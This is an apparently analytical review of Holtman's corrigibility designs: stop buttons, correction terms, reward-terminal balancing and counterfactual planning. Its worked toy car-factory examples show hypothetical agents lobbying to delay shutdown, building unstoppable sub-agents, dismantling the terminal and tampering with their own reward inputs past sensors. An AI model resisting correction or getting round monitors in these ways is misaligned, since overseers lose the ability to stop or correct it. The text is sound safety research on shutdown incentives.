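That assumption is harder to meet than it looks, because an R′_N agent can have a reason to avoid the button press even if R_N contains no term for the button. The correction term is calculated for a factory that goes on making petrol cars after people have told it to stop. Real people would intervene. If they cut the power after one step, V(R′_N, R′_N x) would be 20 instead of 173.0, and the agent would gain by delaying the press. The theorem would still hold, since an R′_N agent would also delay the press, but requirement 2 would fail. Yudkowsky and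 Taylor had raised a similar objection to Armstrong's causal counterfactual.

Holtman supports the two parts of requirement 4 differently. For the agent's own later versions, he relies on the proof that the agent protects R_S. That proof holds for the original correction term, and the protection is only as strong as the expected loss from a change. For other machines that the agent builds, he offers simulations and an informal argument that advanced agents will want to keep control of their sub-agents.

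## Would the 2019 agent build machines that ignore the button?

The proof that Holtman's agent protects R_S concerns only the reward function in its own computer. An agent can keep its shutdown goal and still be unable to carry it out, because the equipment it needs has broken down or because machines it built earlier keep running. Soares and colleagues thought that meeting requirement 4, on sub-agents and successors, would be harder than solving the problem of the bad bets. Holtman's agent doesn't meet it with f_c alone. Holtman added a second term to the reward function so that the agent would maintain the equipment it needs for shutdown, and this term also affects which machines the agent builds.

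### Investments that ignore the coming press

Holtman first tested what the agent with f_c invests in. At step 3, the agent could stop making petrol cars for one step to raise the assembly line's output of electric cars above 10 per step. It declined when the new output was 15 or 20 and accepted when it was 25 or more. Under the normal goal, 20 electric cars earn only as much as 10 petrol cars, so raising output to 20 or fewer gains nothing for an agent that plans as if it will follow that goal forever.

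Improving 20 cars would reduce production at step 3 by 20. It would add 10 in each of the 19 steps after people press the button, or about 57 in total when discounted to step 3. The agent turns the improvement down even though it can predict the press exactly.

In a second test, the agent could give up a step of production to double its output of petrol cars. It did so even at step 6, and never used the improvement. The first half of f_c is calculated for an imaginary factory that goes on making petrol cars, where the investment pays off. Holtman counts such wasted investment among the costs of corrigibility.

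Neglected maintenance is more dangerous. In another version of the factory, something will disable electric car production at step 10 unless the agent prevents it at step 3, giving up one petrol car to do so. The uncorrected agent prevents it, but the agent with f_c does not. After the press, the agent with f_c makes electric cars for three steps and then nothing for the remaining 16, so it loses 160 electric cars to save one petrol car.

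The correction term cancels this loss in the agent's calculation. With a working electric line, the press is worth 86.5 + 173.0 − 86.5 = 173.0. If the line will fail after three steps, the agent can expect only 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1 under R_S, but f_c subtracts 27.1 instead of 86.5. The press is therefore still worth 27.1 + 173.0 − 27.1 = 173.0.

### A floor under the shutdown score

Holtman's remedy is a penalty that depends on how well the shutdown goal could be served:

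g_c(rx, sy) = −10,000 if V(R_S, R_S x) < τ, and 0 otherwise.

V(R_S, R_S x) is the score that an agent holding only R_S would expect if it took over in the current state of the world. The lowest acceptable score is τ, which Holtman set to 5 in all his simulations. The agent receives the penalty at every step in which the score is below τ.

The penalty is part of the normal goal, R′_N = R_N + g_c, so it applies before the press and also enters f_c, whose first half is V(R′_N, R′_N x). In the maintenance example, it influences the agent through f_c. If the agent neglects the electric line, an R_S agent could not earn anything from step 10 onwards. People will have pressed the button by then, so the real agent would never incur the penalty. But f_c is calculated as if the factory kept running under the normal goal until step 25, so it includes a penalty of 10,000 at each step from step 10. In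 the simulation, the agent gave up one petrol car to avoid this.

Holtman added a sixth requirement, that the agent must have an incentive to maintain the sensors and actuators (the parts through which it observes and acts) that it will need for an at least minimally successful shutdown.

Soares and colleagues asked how much an agent should give up to preserve its shutdown behaviour. With g_c, the agent will give up as much as 10,000 per step to stay above the floor, but nothing to rise further above it. Builders have to choose both numbers, and to choose the floor they need to know how R_S will score situations they may not have foreseen.

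### Stoppable and unstoppable assembly lines

Holtman tested sub-agents by letting the agent build a second assembly line at step 3. A sub-agent runs the line, which makes ten petrol cars per step. One kind of sub-agent stops production when the main agent sends it a signal. The other cannot process the signal, so it keeps making petrol cars. Both cost the same to build.

| Correction | Which line the agent builds | When it sends the stop signal | Does it lobby? |
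|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stoppable | Just before the press | Yes, for delay |
| f_c | Either (it is indifferent) | After the press, if the line is stoppable | No |
| f_c and g_c | Stoppable | After the press | No |
| 0.9 × f_c | Stoppable | After the press | Yes, a little, for delay |

The uncorrected agent builds the stoppable line because it looks ahead to the press, after which each petrol car lowers its utility by 2. It sends the signal one step before the press because the sub-agent takes a step to respond. The agents with the full f_c send it only after the press, and the second line makes ten more petrol cars in the meantime.

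With f_c alone, the agent values both lines as an agent that pursued the normal goal forever would. Such an agent would never send the signal, so a line's ability to receive it adds no value. Holtman's trace shows indifference only because he set it up so that building either line meant giving up the same number of cars. If the stoppable line had required giving up one more car, this agent would have built the other one, just as it refused to give up one car to save its electric line.

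The floor changes this. Suppose an R_S agent took over at the time of the press, with 19 steps left. With an unstoppable second line, at each step it would earn at most 10 from its own electric cars and lose 20 on the other line's petrol cars, for a total of −86.5. With a stoppable line, it would lose 20 only in the first step and expect a total of 66.5. The unstoppable line therefore incurs the penalty, and the agent would now give up much more reward to have the stoppable one.

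This also works for the building site example described earlier, where disobedient machines had a shutdown score of −1,000 and obedient ones had 0. Any floor between those two scores would make the agent build obedient machines. The 2015 design had no comparable feature.

However, the agent can still build unstoppable machines that do less damage. An unstoppable line that made two petrol cars per step would leave an R_S agent with 10 − 4 = 6 per step, which is above the floor even in the last step. The agent would be indifferent between this line and a stoppable one at the same price, and would choose the unstoppable one if it were cheaper. After the button press, the unstoppable line would make 38 petrol cars that people no longer wanted.

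The last row of the table shows an alternative that Holtman tried, in which the agent receives only nine tenths of the correction term. The press is then worth 0.9 × V(R′_N, R′_N x) + 0.1 × V(R_S, R_S x), so a tenth of the value under R_S counts in the agent's earlier decisions, which is enough to make it build the stoppable line. But in the ordinary factory, the press would be worth 0.9 × 173.0 + 0.1 × 86.5 = 164.4 instead of 173.0, and the agent gains by delaying it. Armstrong's ε worked in a similar way, but his version kept the full compensation for the old goal. The press would therefore be worth slightly more than no press, which would give the agent a weak reason to make it happen sooner.

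### Engines instead of cars

The floor works only for damage that R_S measures. Holtman gives the example of a sub-agent that makes petrol engines for the main assembly line. R_S counts finished cars, so making engines after the button is pressed does not lower the agent's reward. None of the agents in the table therefore has any reason to give the engine maker a stop function, even though Requirement 4 covers every sub-agent.

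Holtman expects advanced agents to have an incentive to build stoppable sub-agents anyway. An agent in an unpredictable world can't be sure which sub-goals it will pursue later, so it does better with sub-agents it can stop and redirect, even if adding those controls takes extra resources. For the rest of the paper, he assumes that this incentive is enough to satisfy requirement 4, though he would welcome additional safeguards.

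The agent has a plausible but limited incentive to build machines that can be stopped. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it will need fewer engines, and that an unstoppable engine maker would then waste 100 units of utility, so a stop function is worth 5 units to the agent. People might also need to stop the engine maker after the button is pressed, but the corrected agent gives that no value because it plans as if it will follow the normal goal forever. Holtman's simulator could not show the natural incentive because his simulated agent predicts the future perfectly and never needs to change its plans.

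Even a sub-agent with a stop function might keep running. After the button is pressed, the agent optimizes only R_S, which gives it no reason to stop the engines unless they use up something it needs for electric cars.

Holtman also considered other safeguards. Society could ensure that components with built-in stop functions are always the cheapest on the market, so that an agent buying parts would choose them. Builders could also add a penalty to R_S or g_c for any unstoppable sub-agent the agent has created. They would have to define "created by the agent" and "stopped" with as few loopholes as possible, a problem much like defining shutdown.

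Some activities also have no clear owner. If the agent subsidises an engine-building club like the one mentioned earlier, it will probably stop paying after the button press, but it isn't clear whether the agent may disband the club, or must prevent the members from restarting it with their own money. Holtman suggests using property rights to draw the boundary. "Stopping" could then mean minimising motion and energy use in the parts of the world the agent owns.

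### Does the floor make the agent want a press?

In an online discussion in 2023, a commenter argued that g_c upsets the balance that f_c creates, because g_c makes shutdown after a press more rewarding and Holtman never adjusted f_c to match. If so, the agent would gain by getting the button pressed. Holtman replied that g_c exists to preserve the equipment needed for shutdown, and that a motive to press the button would have shown up as lobbying in his simulations and made his proof impossible.

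The definitions support Holtman on this point. The penalty is part of R′_N, not of R_S, and f_c includes it automatically. Suppose the electric line has broken down beyond repair with 19 steps left, and the agent is penalized at every step. If nobody presses the button, the agent expects about 173 from petrol cars and −86,500 from penalties, a total of roughly −86,300. If people press the button now, the penalties stop and the agent earns nothing under R_S. But f_c immediately gives it the same −86,300, so it gains nothing from the press.

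If Holtman had applied the penalty before the button was pressed and left it out of f_c, the commenter's conclusion would have been right, because the agent could have escaped the penalty by having someone press the button.

But the proof shows only that the agent treats the button as an R′_N agent would, and R′_N now includes g_c. An R′_N agent would want a press if the press itself raised the shutdown score above the floor. Holtman argues that this can't create a motive to lobby, because the contribution of g_c does not depend on when the press happens. That is true in his factories, where an R_S agent would switch to electric cars at once whether or not anyone had pressed the button, but not for a machine that responds to the button directly.

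### A choice between two machines

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024), by johnswentworth, sets out a different design for the same problem. When a reader suggested in the comments that Holtman had already solved it, johnswentworth replied that Holtman's agent would build successors that resist shutdown. He argued that before the button is pressed, the agent acts as if it will pursue R′_N forever, so it has no reason to make its successors obey a button. He suspected that Holtman had overlooked the part of f_c that cancels R_S in his proof about protecting R_S.

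The proof does account for that part, since f_c subtracts what an agent with an undamaged R_S would achieve. But the proof doesn't cover other machines, so the objection could be right even if the proof is correct.

The reader replied that, in the simulations, an agent with f_c alone is indifferent between stoppable and unstoppable sub-agents, while an agent with g_c prefers stoppable ones. johnswentworth then offered a test case. At the start, the agent must build one of two machines, and it has no further choices. One makes a petrol car at every step forever. The other does the same until someone presses the button, then switches to electric cars. He predicted that an agent with f_c alone would prefer the first machine, and expected, with less confidence, that adding g_c would not change this.

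The exchange contains no calculation, but we can do one from Holtman's definitions. We assume that people press the button after six steps, and we use the discount factor of 0.9 from Holtman's simulations. Under R_N, the disobedient machine is worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20. The obedient machine earns 9.4 from six steps of petrol cars. Its electric cars are worth 10 at the time of the press, which is discounted to 5.3 at the start, for a total of 14.7.

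With f_c alone, the agent uses these values. When the button is pressed, the disobedient machine's future is worth −20 under R_S and 20 under R_N, so the correction term is 20 − (−20) = 40 and the agent's total from that point is −20 + 40 = 20. The obedient machine's future is worth 10 under either goal, so the correction term is 0 and the total is 10. The agent therefore builds the disobedient machine, and johnswentworth's first prediction is correct.

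Holtman's simulation gave a different result because his stoppable line stops only when the main agent signals it to. In the imaginary factory behind f_c, the agent never sends that signal, so a stoppable line makes as many petrol cars as an unstoppable one. The machine in the test case instead responds directly to the button. The correction term starts from the real state of the world after the press. By then this machine has already switched to electric cars, and an agent pursuing the normal goal couldn't switch it back.

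On this example, f_c does worse than the 2015 correction term. With that term, the agent values each machine as if nobody will press the button. Both machines would then make petrol cars forever and be worth 20, so the 2015 agent would be indifferent between them, as long as it assigned some probability to the button staying unpressed.

The choice would come out the other way if it concerned the agent's own reward function. Suppose the agent makes the cars itself, one per step, and can rewrite R_S at the start so that it will go on making petrol cars after the press. By the formula that Holtman used in his proof, the press would then be worth −20 + 20 − 10 = −10 to it, against 20 if it leaves R_S alone. Valued from the start, with f_c but no floor, the four options are:

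| What makes the cars | Switches to electric cars after the press | Keeps making petrol cars |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 20 | 4.1 |
| A separate machine | 14.7 | 20 |

The assembly line produces the same cars in both rows, yet the agent refuses to become disobedient itself but prefers to build a disobedient machine. It protects its shutdown goal, but not its ability to achieve that goal.

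Copies of the agent count as separate machines too. Copying itself may take fewer resources than building another capable agent any other way, and an exact copy would obey the button. But with f_c alone, the agent would prefer a copy that didn't. In this example, it would edit the copy if doing so reduced its utility by less than 5.3, the difference between 20 and 14.7.

Holtman had originally blamed the 2015 failure partly on a model that kept the agent's goal outside the world, but he wrote in a later comment that he no longer fully supported this view. He now thought that Soares and colleagues had used a conditional probability where they needed a counterfactual of the kind developed by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causation. Such a counterfactual changes one event in a model of the world without treating the change as evidence about its causes. His later view explains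 the bad bets well but not the disobedient machines, since f_c contains no such conditional probability and still favours them.

### What the floor does to the two machines

The agent changes its choice when g_c is at a floor of 5. An R_S agent that took over with the disobedient machine would expect −20 at any time, so the penalty applies at every step. The discounted penalties add up to 100,000, excluding the step in which the agent chooses.

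The obedient machine incurs penalties as well. When the press is k steps away, an R_S agent would have to put up with k steps of petrol cars before the machine switched, so its expected score is

−20 + 30 × 0.9^k.

This comes to −4.1 with six steps to go, then −2.3, −0.3, 1.9 and 4.3. It passes the floor only in the last step before the press, when it reaches 7. The penalties for the first five steps add up to about 41,000, which is much less than 100,000, so the agent builds the obedient machine. On this point, johnswentworth's less confident prediction was wrong.

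But the agent now has a strong incentive to hasten the press. If people pressed the button after one step instead of six, the obedient machine would incur no penalties, and normal reward would fall by only 3.7. The agent cannot act on this incentive in the test case because it has no further choices. If it could lobby, it would lobby for an earlier press, and requirement 3 would fail. The 2023 commenter was right that g_c can give an agent an incentive to seek a press, though not for the reason given, since the balance between the two goals holds and an agent pursuing R′_N alone would lobby in the same way.

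A lower floor helps only if people press the button soon enough. With a floor of −5 and a press after six steps, the obedient machine incurs no penalties and the disobedient one still does. If the press is seven steps away, the obedient machine's score starts at −5.7 and the problem returns. The longer people wait, the closer the obedient machine's score gets to the disobedient machine's −20, so no fixed floor can separate the two for every delay.

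The design in johnswentworth's own post has no fixed floor. One part of the agent pursues the normal goal, another pursues shutdown, and each can veto the agent's actions. The agent therefore can't build a machine that serves the shutdown goal worse than some default action would. But someone has to choose the default, and if it is to do nothing, the part that pursues shutdown may accept that and veto everything else.

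Holtman's agent has a better option if a third machine is available that makes petrol cars until the agent itself tells it to switch. An R_S agent could switch this machine at once and expect 10, which is above the floor however far off the button press is. The machine incurs no penalties, gives the agent no reason to bring the press forward, and is worth the full 20 under the normal goal. An agent with f_c and g_c would therefore choose it over either of the others, unless it cost much more.

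People could then control the machine only through the agent. If the agent broke down before it could send the signal, the machine would keep making petrol cars after someone pressed the button. The floor does not account for this failure, because g_c measures what a working R_S agent could achieve.

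## How did the 2020 paper let people keep correcting a running agent?

The 2019 agent has one button, which activates a shutdown goal, and the agent defends that goal even against owners who have found a mistake in it. Holtman (2020), in *Towards AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, replaced the button with an input terminal, where authorised people can upload a new reward function as often as they like. A longer version of this conference paper adds proofs and a second part on how proofs about a model relate to real machines.

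### Container and payload

The agent has two reward functions. The payload reward function describes the current task, such as making petrol cars, and people can replace it through the terminal. The container reward function is built into the agent's computer and never changes. It rewards the agent according to the payload the terminal currently supplies, and it compensates the agent when the payload changes. The agent tends to protect its goals, and Holtman wanted that tendency to apply only to the container, so that people could still correct the payload.

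This eases the third defect from 2015, the need to write a correct shutdown goal in advance. If the first shutdown procedure leaves dangerous machinery running, people can upload a better one. They can also write new goals while the agent is running. But they can't correct the container this way. Holtman also warned that people may not survive the discovery of a loophole in a payload.

Without compensation, the terminal would be dangerous because the agent could earn unlimited reward by getting someone to upload a payload that returns an infinite number at every step. Like Soares and colleagues, Holtman didn't want to rely on penalties for manipulation.

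### The balancing term

Holtman writes a state of the world as ipx. Here i is the current payload, p is the payload one step earlier, and x is everything else, including the people and the physical terminal. The container reward for a step from x to x′ is

R(ipx, i′p′x′) = i(x, x′) + V_p(ipx) − V_i(ipx).

V_p(ipx) is the value an agent would expect from this state if it pursued only payload p forever, and V_i(ipx) is the same for payload i. As long as nobody uploads anything, i equals p and the two values cancel. After an upload, the values differ for one step, and the agent receives the difference once. This extends the 2019 correction term to any pair of goals and any number of changes.

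Suppose people switch the car factory to electric cars, then decide to switch back to petrol with 11 steps left. The electric payload is worth 68.6 to the agent, and the petrol payload would be worth 137.2. The balancing term is 68.6 − 137.2 = −68.6, which lowers the value of switching to petrol to 68.6. The agent therefore has no reason to lobby for or against the change.

Holtman uses a similar reversal to show the design's limits. The agent will not stop people from going back to petrol cars, even if that worsens global warming, so the terminal makes the agent safer but does not necessarily make the world safer.

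### Two proved properties

Under the first property, S1, the agent takes the same action in every state as an agent with only the current payload would. This requires the terminal to keep a correct record, so that p at the next step always equals i at the current step.

The proof counts upwards from the end of the agent's life. It shows that the agent values every state at V_p(ipx). With no steps left, both values are zero. Now suppose the claim holds with n steps left, and consider a state with n + 1. In the next state, the previous payload will be today's i, so the agent values that state at V_i. It therefore chooses its action by

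i(x, x′) + γV_i(i′p′x′),

which is how an agent pursuing i chooses. The best action gives a total of V_i(ipx), and adding the balancing term gives

V_i(ipx) + V_p(ipx) − V_i(ipx) = V_p(ipx).

The claim therefore also holds with n + 1 steps left. For an agent with no final step, Holtman assumes that rewards are bounded and takes the limit. His text at this point equates the agent's value with V_i instead of V_p. This looks like a slip, but the result still holds because the induction gives the right equation.

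The proof is much shorter than the 2019 one because the container is outside the modelled world, where nothing can damage it. Holtman relies on the earlier paper for the claim that an agent will protect its container.

The second property, S2, is that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the terminal's future signals. Formally, if two worlds differ only in how future payloads come about, the agent acts identically in both. For example, people might choose the payloads in one world, and a random number generator might choose them in the other.

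S2 requires that the signal inside the agent's computer affect x, the rest of the world, only through the agent's actions. The physical terminal is part of x, so S2 does not stop the agent from taking the terminal apart for spare parts.

### An agent that meets the requirements and still lobbies

Holtman later described this paper's simulation as a two-player game between the agent and the people. It is again set in the car factory, and the people's move is now to upload the electric payload. With the balancing term, the agent never lobbied to delay the upload, however much lobbying power it had.

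Holtman then let the people attack the factory. If they upload the electric payload and the factory keeps making petrol cars, they conclude that something has broken. After three such steps, they attack and permanently disable the petrol car equipment, leaving the electric line intact. The agent can lobby to delay the attack as well as the upload.

The attack never happens in the real factory, because the agent switches to electric cars as soon as people tell it to. But the balancing term includes V_p, which describes a virtual future where an agent with the old payload ignores the upload and the people do attack.

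| Lobbying power | What the real agent does before the upload | What happens in the virtual future |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Makes petrol cars | People attack after three steps |
| 0.2 and 0.3 | Makes petrol cars | The agent lobbies and delays the attack a little |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | Makes petrol cars, then lobbies to delay the upload | The agent lobbies and delays the attack further |
| 1, 2 and 5 | Makes petrol cars | The agent delays the attack until the end, or prevents it |

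The effect shows in the compensation. With 19 steps left and no attack, V_p is 173.0. If people attack after three steps, the virtual agent earns 20 + 18 + 16.2 from petrol cars and then only 10 per step from electric ones, before discounting, so V_p falls to 113.6. The upload now leaves the agent almost 60 worse off than no upload would, so the agent has a reason to postpone it.

Holtman doesn't explain why the lobbying appears only at middling powers, but a rough calculation fits the results. A lobbying step just before the upload reduces reward by 2. At a power of 0.3, it moves the attack back by 0.3 of a step, which adds 3 to reward about five steps later. After discounting, that gain is 1.8, less than the 2 lost. At a power of 0.4, the gain is 4 about six steps later, or 2.1 after discounting, which is enough to make up for the loss.

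At a power of 1 or more, each lobbying step after the upload delays the attack by at least a full step. The virtual agent can then hold off the people for the rest of the factory's life, so the real agent has no need to delay the upload. Holtman found it encouraging that the layer works better as the agent grows more powerful. The reason is less reassuring, since the powerful agent leaves the upload alone only because it calculates that the virtual people would lose the fight.

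Both theorems hold here. An agent whose only goal was petrol cars would also delay the upload, as S1 implies. S2 holds because the agent would lobby just as much if someone had cut the cable between the terminal and its computer. Its lobbying targets people's decisions and memories, which are part of x, rather than the signal i.

In the 2020 revision of his earlier paper, Holtman wrote that this agent provably satisfies all five requirements of 2015, and his own sixth, yet is less corrigible than we would ideally like. The proof depends on reading requirement 2, which forbids preventing a button press, as indifference to the signal. Read in ordinary language, the requirement is broken by an agent that works to postpone a correction. Soares and colleagues wanted to protect people's ability to intervene, but the property Holtman could prove concerns a variable inside a computer, which shows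 how much of a requirement's purpose can be lost when it is formalized.

Adding "do not manipulate people" to the list would not close the gap unless someone could define manipulation precisely, and Holtman considers it intractable to measure manipulation without leaving loopholes. Builders could use cameras to detect and penalise a robot restraining someone on the way to the terminal, but they can't build a sensor for every kind of undue influence.

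Holtman offered no complete remedy. He was looking for better balancing terms, for example by altering the payloads used in the two virtual futures, and did not know whether anyone could remove the incentive in all real cases. His *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), which redesigns the terminal, warns that making the virtual people stronger, so that the agent avoids conflict with them, may make the real agent more dangerous. Stronger people would do more damage after an ignored upload, which would give the agent more reason to prevent the upload.

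### Keeping the agent ready for a new goal

Because of S1, the agent plans as if its current payload will last forever. Holtman calls this bureaucratic blindness and compares it to a government agency that grants solar panel subsidies until a new policy takes effect, even if its staff know that the subsidies don't work. He also points to companies where project teams leave the risk of cancellation out of their plans. Such a team doesn't lobby management to keep the project alive, so management stays in control.

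The blindness has a price, as the 2019 agent's neglected maintenance showed. A terminal is of little use if the agent has scrapped the equipment that the next payload will need. In 2019, Holtman had set a floor under how well the agent could serve one known shutdown goal. With a terminal, nobody knows what the next goal will be, so he proposed a penalty based on a large set F of possible payloads:

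R_PF(x, x′) = R_P(x, x′) + Σ C_k(V_k(x)).

R_P is the reward for making cars. For each payload k in F, V_k(x) is the reward an agent would expect if it switched to that payload now, and C_k penalizes a low V_k(x). If F includes a payload for making paperclips, the agent has a reason to keep machinery that it could convert to making paperclips. The penalties are part of the payload, so people can adjust them through the terminal.

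Holtman compares this with attainable utility preservation, a method by Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli that also bases penalties on how well the agent could pursue a set of other reward functions, which may even be random. They designed it to stop an agent with a badly written goal from doing irreversible damage to its surroundings, whereas Holtman wants to keep the agent's own sensors and machinery flexible. Turner and colleagues tested agents that learn in small grid worlds, while Holtman's simulated agents know everything from the start.

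The similarity suggests that one set of penalties might serve both purposes, depending on the payloads chosen. A factory could poison a river and still be able to make cars, paperclips and furniture, if none of those payloads depends on the river.

Holtman also expected flexibility penalties to encourage the agent to build only sub-agents that it can easily stop or redirect. He acknowledged that the mathematics of sub-agents remained largely open. According to game theory, building a machine that nobody can stop is advantageous in some competitive situations.

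### From a proof to a machine

Holtman compares such proofs with bridge building to explain their value. An engineer can simulate a bridge under many conditions and require the load on every beam to stay below a third of the steel's strength. But the simulation can't show that a safety factor of three is enough. Manufacturers can measure how much their steel varies, but nobody can be sure what storms will come or how wind and traffic might make the bridge swing.

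Engineers answer such questions within what Holtman calls a safety culture, a set of written and unwritten rules for deciding what science alone can't settle. These rules reflect values as well as evidence. Car makers, for example, accept more deaths per kilometre than aircraft makers do.

Unlike the bridge simulation, S1 and S2 hold for every possible environment, so nobody has to describe the real one correctly. But in the model, nothing can damage the agent's computer, whereas a real computer can lose power, and the agent's own robots can break into it.

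Builders can narrow this gap by making the model more realistic or by making the machine more like the model. Holtman did the first by designing an agent that learns and has limited memory and computing time. For the second, he sketched a factory with the agent's computer in a separate building and the terminal further away. Sensors watch an empty five-metre zone around the computer, and the agent incurs a penalty if anything enters it.

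The size of the penalty matters because the agent could gain by breaking in and feeding itself false production figures. Holtman caps the reward from the car counter at twice the expected output. If the agent expects to make 10 cars per step, each worth 1, the cap is 20 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, false figures can then yield at most 20 + 18 + 16.2 + … = 200, so a penalty above 200 outweighs this gain if it is certain to apply. A vastly larger penalty could lead the agent to build defences that endanger innocent people.

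This works only if the agent predicts the penalty correctly. In Holtman's thought experiment, the agent paints pink polka dots on a robot and sends it into the computer building. Its learning system has never seen such a robot there, and wrongly predicts only a 0.027% chance per step that the sensors will notice. The agent then expects the penalty of 200 described above to average only 0.054 per step, against a gain of up to 10 from false figures. Even a penalty of 10,000 would average only 2.7. The robot damages the computer, and the factory later explodes.

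The theorems do not rule this out, because they concern which goal the agent pursues, not whether it predicts the results correctly. S2 remains true even if the real terminal sends random values for p, because Holtman's learning agent plans with a model built to satisfy the conditions on the terminal. A proof of S2 is therefore good evidence about one of the agent's motives, but no evidence that the builders wired the terminal properly.

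Holtman thought engineers could estimate the polka-dot risk fairly well by testing how a learning system responds to objects entering a building. He was less confident about estimating the risk that the agent speeds up production and unknowingly starts a process that blows up the factory 20 minutes later. Estimating the risk is harder still when the agent deals with people, who learn and change their behaviour in response to it. He expected each industry to extend its own safety culture to cover such machines, and doubted that a single culture would emerge for all of them.

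## What is counterfactual planning, and is it the same solution in another form?

In January 2021, Holtman switched from balancing the agent's rewards to editing its model of the world. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, the agent learns a model of its surroundings, finds the best action in a deliberately altered version of that model, called the planning world, and then takes the same action in reality. If pressing the stop button has no effect in the planning world, the agent gains nothing there by keeping people from pressing it, so it has no such reason to keep them from pressing the real one. *Counterfactual Planning* (Holtman, 2021), a sequence of five forum posts from that February, reintroduced the notation and several of the designs.

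Counterfactual planning grew out of Holtman's attempt, begun in late 2019, to represent indifference methods as causal influence diagrams, a graphical notation for decisions. His best diagram by 2020 fitted the agent with the balancing term and the agent without it equally well, so it didn't show what made one of them safer. He solved this by dropping the balancing term and drawing two diagrams for each agent.

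### How the two diagrams work

A diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows. Each node stands for something observable, and the arrows into it come from the nodes that determine its value. In Holtman's first example, a dice game, arrows lead from two nodes, a green die and a red die, to a third, the score, which is their sum. To define a counterfactual world, he copies the diagram and changes part of it. If the red die in the copy has a six on every side, the average score there is 9.5 instead of 7.

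Diagrams of agents have three kinds of nodes. Round nodes are states of the world, square nodes are the agent's decisions and diamonds are rewards. The agent's policy is whatever rule for the squares gives the highest expected total of the diamonds,

U = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …].

One diagram, the learning world, shows the real machine in its real surroundings. The other shows the planning world inside the machine's computer. At each time step, the agent does the following:

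1. It adds its latest observation to a record: the previous state, the action it took and the state that followed.
2. Its learning system turns the record into a prediction function L, which gives the probability of each next state for any state and action. L approximates S, the way the surroundings really behave.
3. It builds a planning world that starts from the present state and develops according to L, with the reward nodes its builders chose.
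4. It finds the best policy for the planning world and performs that policy's first action in reality.

If the planning world is the best available forecast, the agent is a factual planner. In a counterfactual planner, the builders make the forecast wrong on purpose. They draw the nodes and arrows themselves and the learning system only fills in the learned function L, so they don't have to search L for the part to change. In the simplest example, they end the planning world after N steps. The agent then has no motive to start projects whose rewards would come after step N, so its overseers have shorter plans to check.

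### A stop button that does nothing in the plan

For the stop button, the learning world has an extra node that records whether the machine is in "go" or "stop" mode. In "go" mode, the machine takes the action chosen in the planning world. Once someone presses the button, the mode changes permanently to "stop", and the machine does nothing or follows a shutdown routine its builders prepared.

The planning world has no mode node, so nothing links the button to the agent's later actions. People there can still press the button, and the agent may predict exactly when they will, but it can keep acting as before. The agent has no direct motive to prevent or cause a press, since the press itself doesn't change what the agent can achieve in the planning world.

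This differs from effective disbelief, in which an agent acts as if an event could never happen. In the earlier gamble with the mechanical arm, an agent that assumes nobody presses the button infers that it must have won. In the planning world, the arm presses the button after a loss, but the press has no effect. The agent therefore values the gamble at its true 6 and takes the safe 10, so the betting defect of 2015 doesn't arise.

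Holtman argues that only the imagined agent in the planning world has the reward function, while the real machine carries out that agent's choices. This is his reply to the objection that a clever enough agent might notice that the button limits its rewards and remove it. If we want to describe the machine as rational too, we can give it a reward of 1 for doing exactly what its program prescribes. This proves little, because the same trick makes any behaviour rational. But the reply is sound for a machine that meets the specification, because no part of that machine compares the reward it would really collect with and without the button.

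### A ceiling on power

The same design has two interlocks, mechanisms that stop the machine automatically. One is a time limit, in case the overseers become unable to act. The other is meant to stop an intelligence explosion, a gain in ability so fast that people would have no time to press the button. It stops the machine when U, the total reward the agent expects from its best plan, exceeds a ceiling, U_max. Holtman treats U as a measure of power, whether that power comes from intelligence, resources or anything else.

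In the car factory, the best plan under the petrol goal with 25 steps to go is worth 20 + 18 + 16.2 + … = 185.6. Suppose the builders set the ceiling at 300 and the agent finds a way to make 30 petrol cars per step instead of 10. Its best plan is then worth 557, and the interlock stops the agent. The planning world doesn't contain this interlock either, so the agent has no motive to disable it or to keep the value of its plans below the ceiling. A factual planner would have such a motive, because it would foresee losing all its rewards when the machine stopped.

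The ceiling also guards against some kinds of cheating. If the learned model includes a plausible way to feed enormous false production figures into the computer, U jumps above the ceiling and the machine stops. But builders who cap the reward per step, as Holtman also recommends, must set the ceiling below the highest total the cap allows, or U can never exceed the ceiling and trigger the interlock.

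Sub-agents are harder to deal with. U includes what they would achieve for the main agent, so a plan to build a very powerful one may trigger the interlock before the sub-agent is finished. If U exceeds the ceiling only after the sub-agent is running, the interlock stops the main agent but the sub-agent keeps running. The sub-agent probably won't have an interlock, because adding one wouldn't increase reward in the planning world. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes the general problem of stopping sub-agents in an emergency as unsolved.

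### Rerouting the input terminal

In the terminal design, people can upload a new reward function while the agent runs. Holtman splits each state of the world into I, the signal that carries the current reward function to the computer, and X, everything else. In a factual planner, each reward node has an arrow from the signal at the same moment, so an upload changes how the agent scores everything that follows.

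Suppose such an agent has a paperclip goal and can either make 10 paperclips now or upload a function that returns 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ at every step. If it uploads the function, it gives up a reward of 10 now for a vastly larger one a step later. It would fight the people guarding the terminal even if it had only a 1% chance of winning.

In the safer version, Holtman redraws the arrows so that every reward node in the planning world depends on I₀, the signal at the moment of planning. The agent can still consider uploading the huge function, but its reward in the planning world would still be based on paperclips. Uploading would lose it 10 paperclips and gain it nothing, so the agent makes the paperclips.

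People can still correct the agent. When they upload a new function in the real world, it becomes I₀ in the next planning world, and the agent starts to pursue it.

Holtman also gives a formal test, under which an agent is indifferent to a node if replacing the rule that sets the node's value with any other rule leaves U unchanged. He can often check this from the diagram, because the agent is indifferent to a node if no chain of arrows runs from a decision through that node to a reward. Rerouting breaks every such chain through the future signals.

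The chains through X remain, so the agent may still have an incentive to take the terminal apart, as in 2020. Holtman proposes putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping an easier-to-reach supply of scrap metal and spare parts.

### The car factory again

In the car factory, people replace the petrol goal with the electric one after step 6. Until then, I₀ is the petrol goal, so every planning world rewards petrol cars through step 25. People in the planning world also upload the electric goal, but this changes no rewards there. If the agent spent a step lobbying, it would only build one car fewer, so it doesn't lobby. After the real upload, I₀ is the electric goal, and the agent builds electric cars for the remaining 19 steps. This is exactly what the corrected agent of 2019 does.

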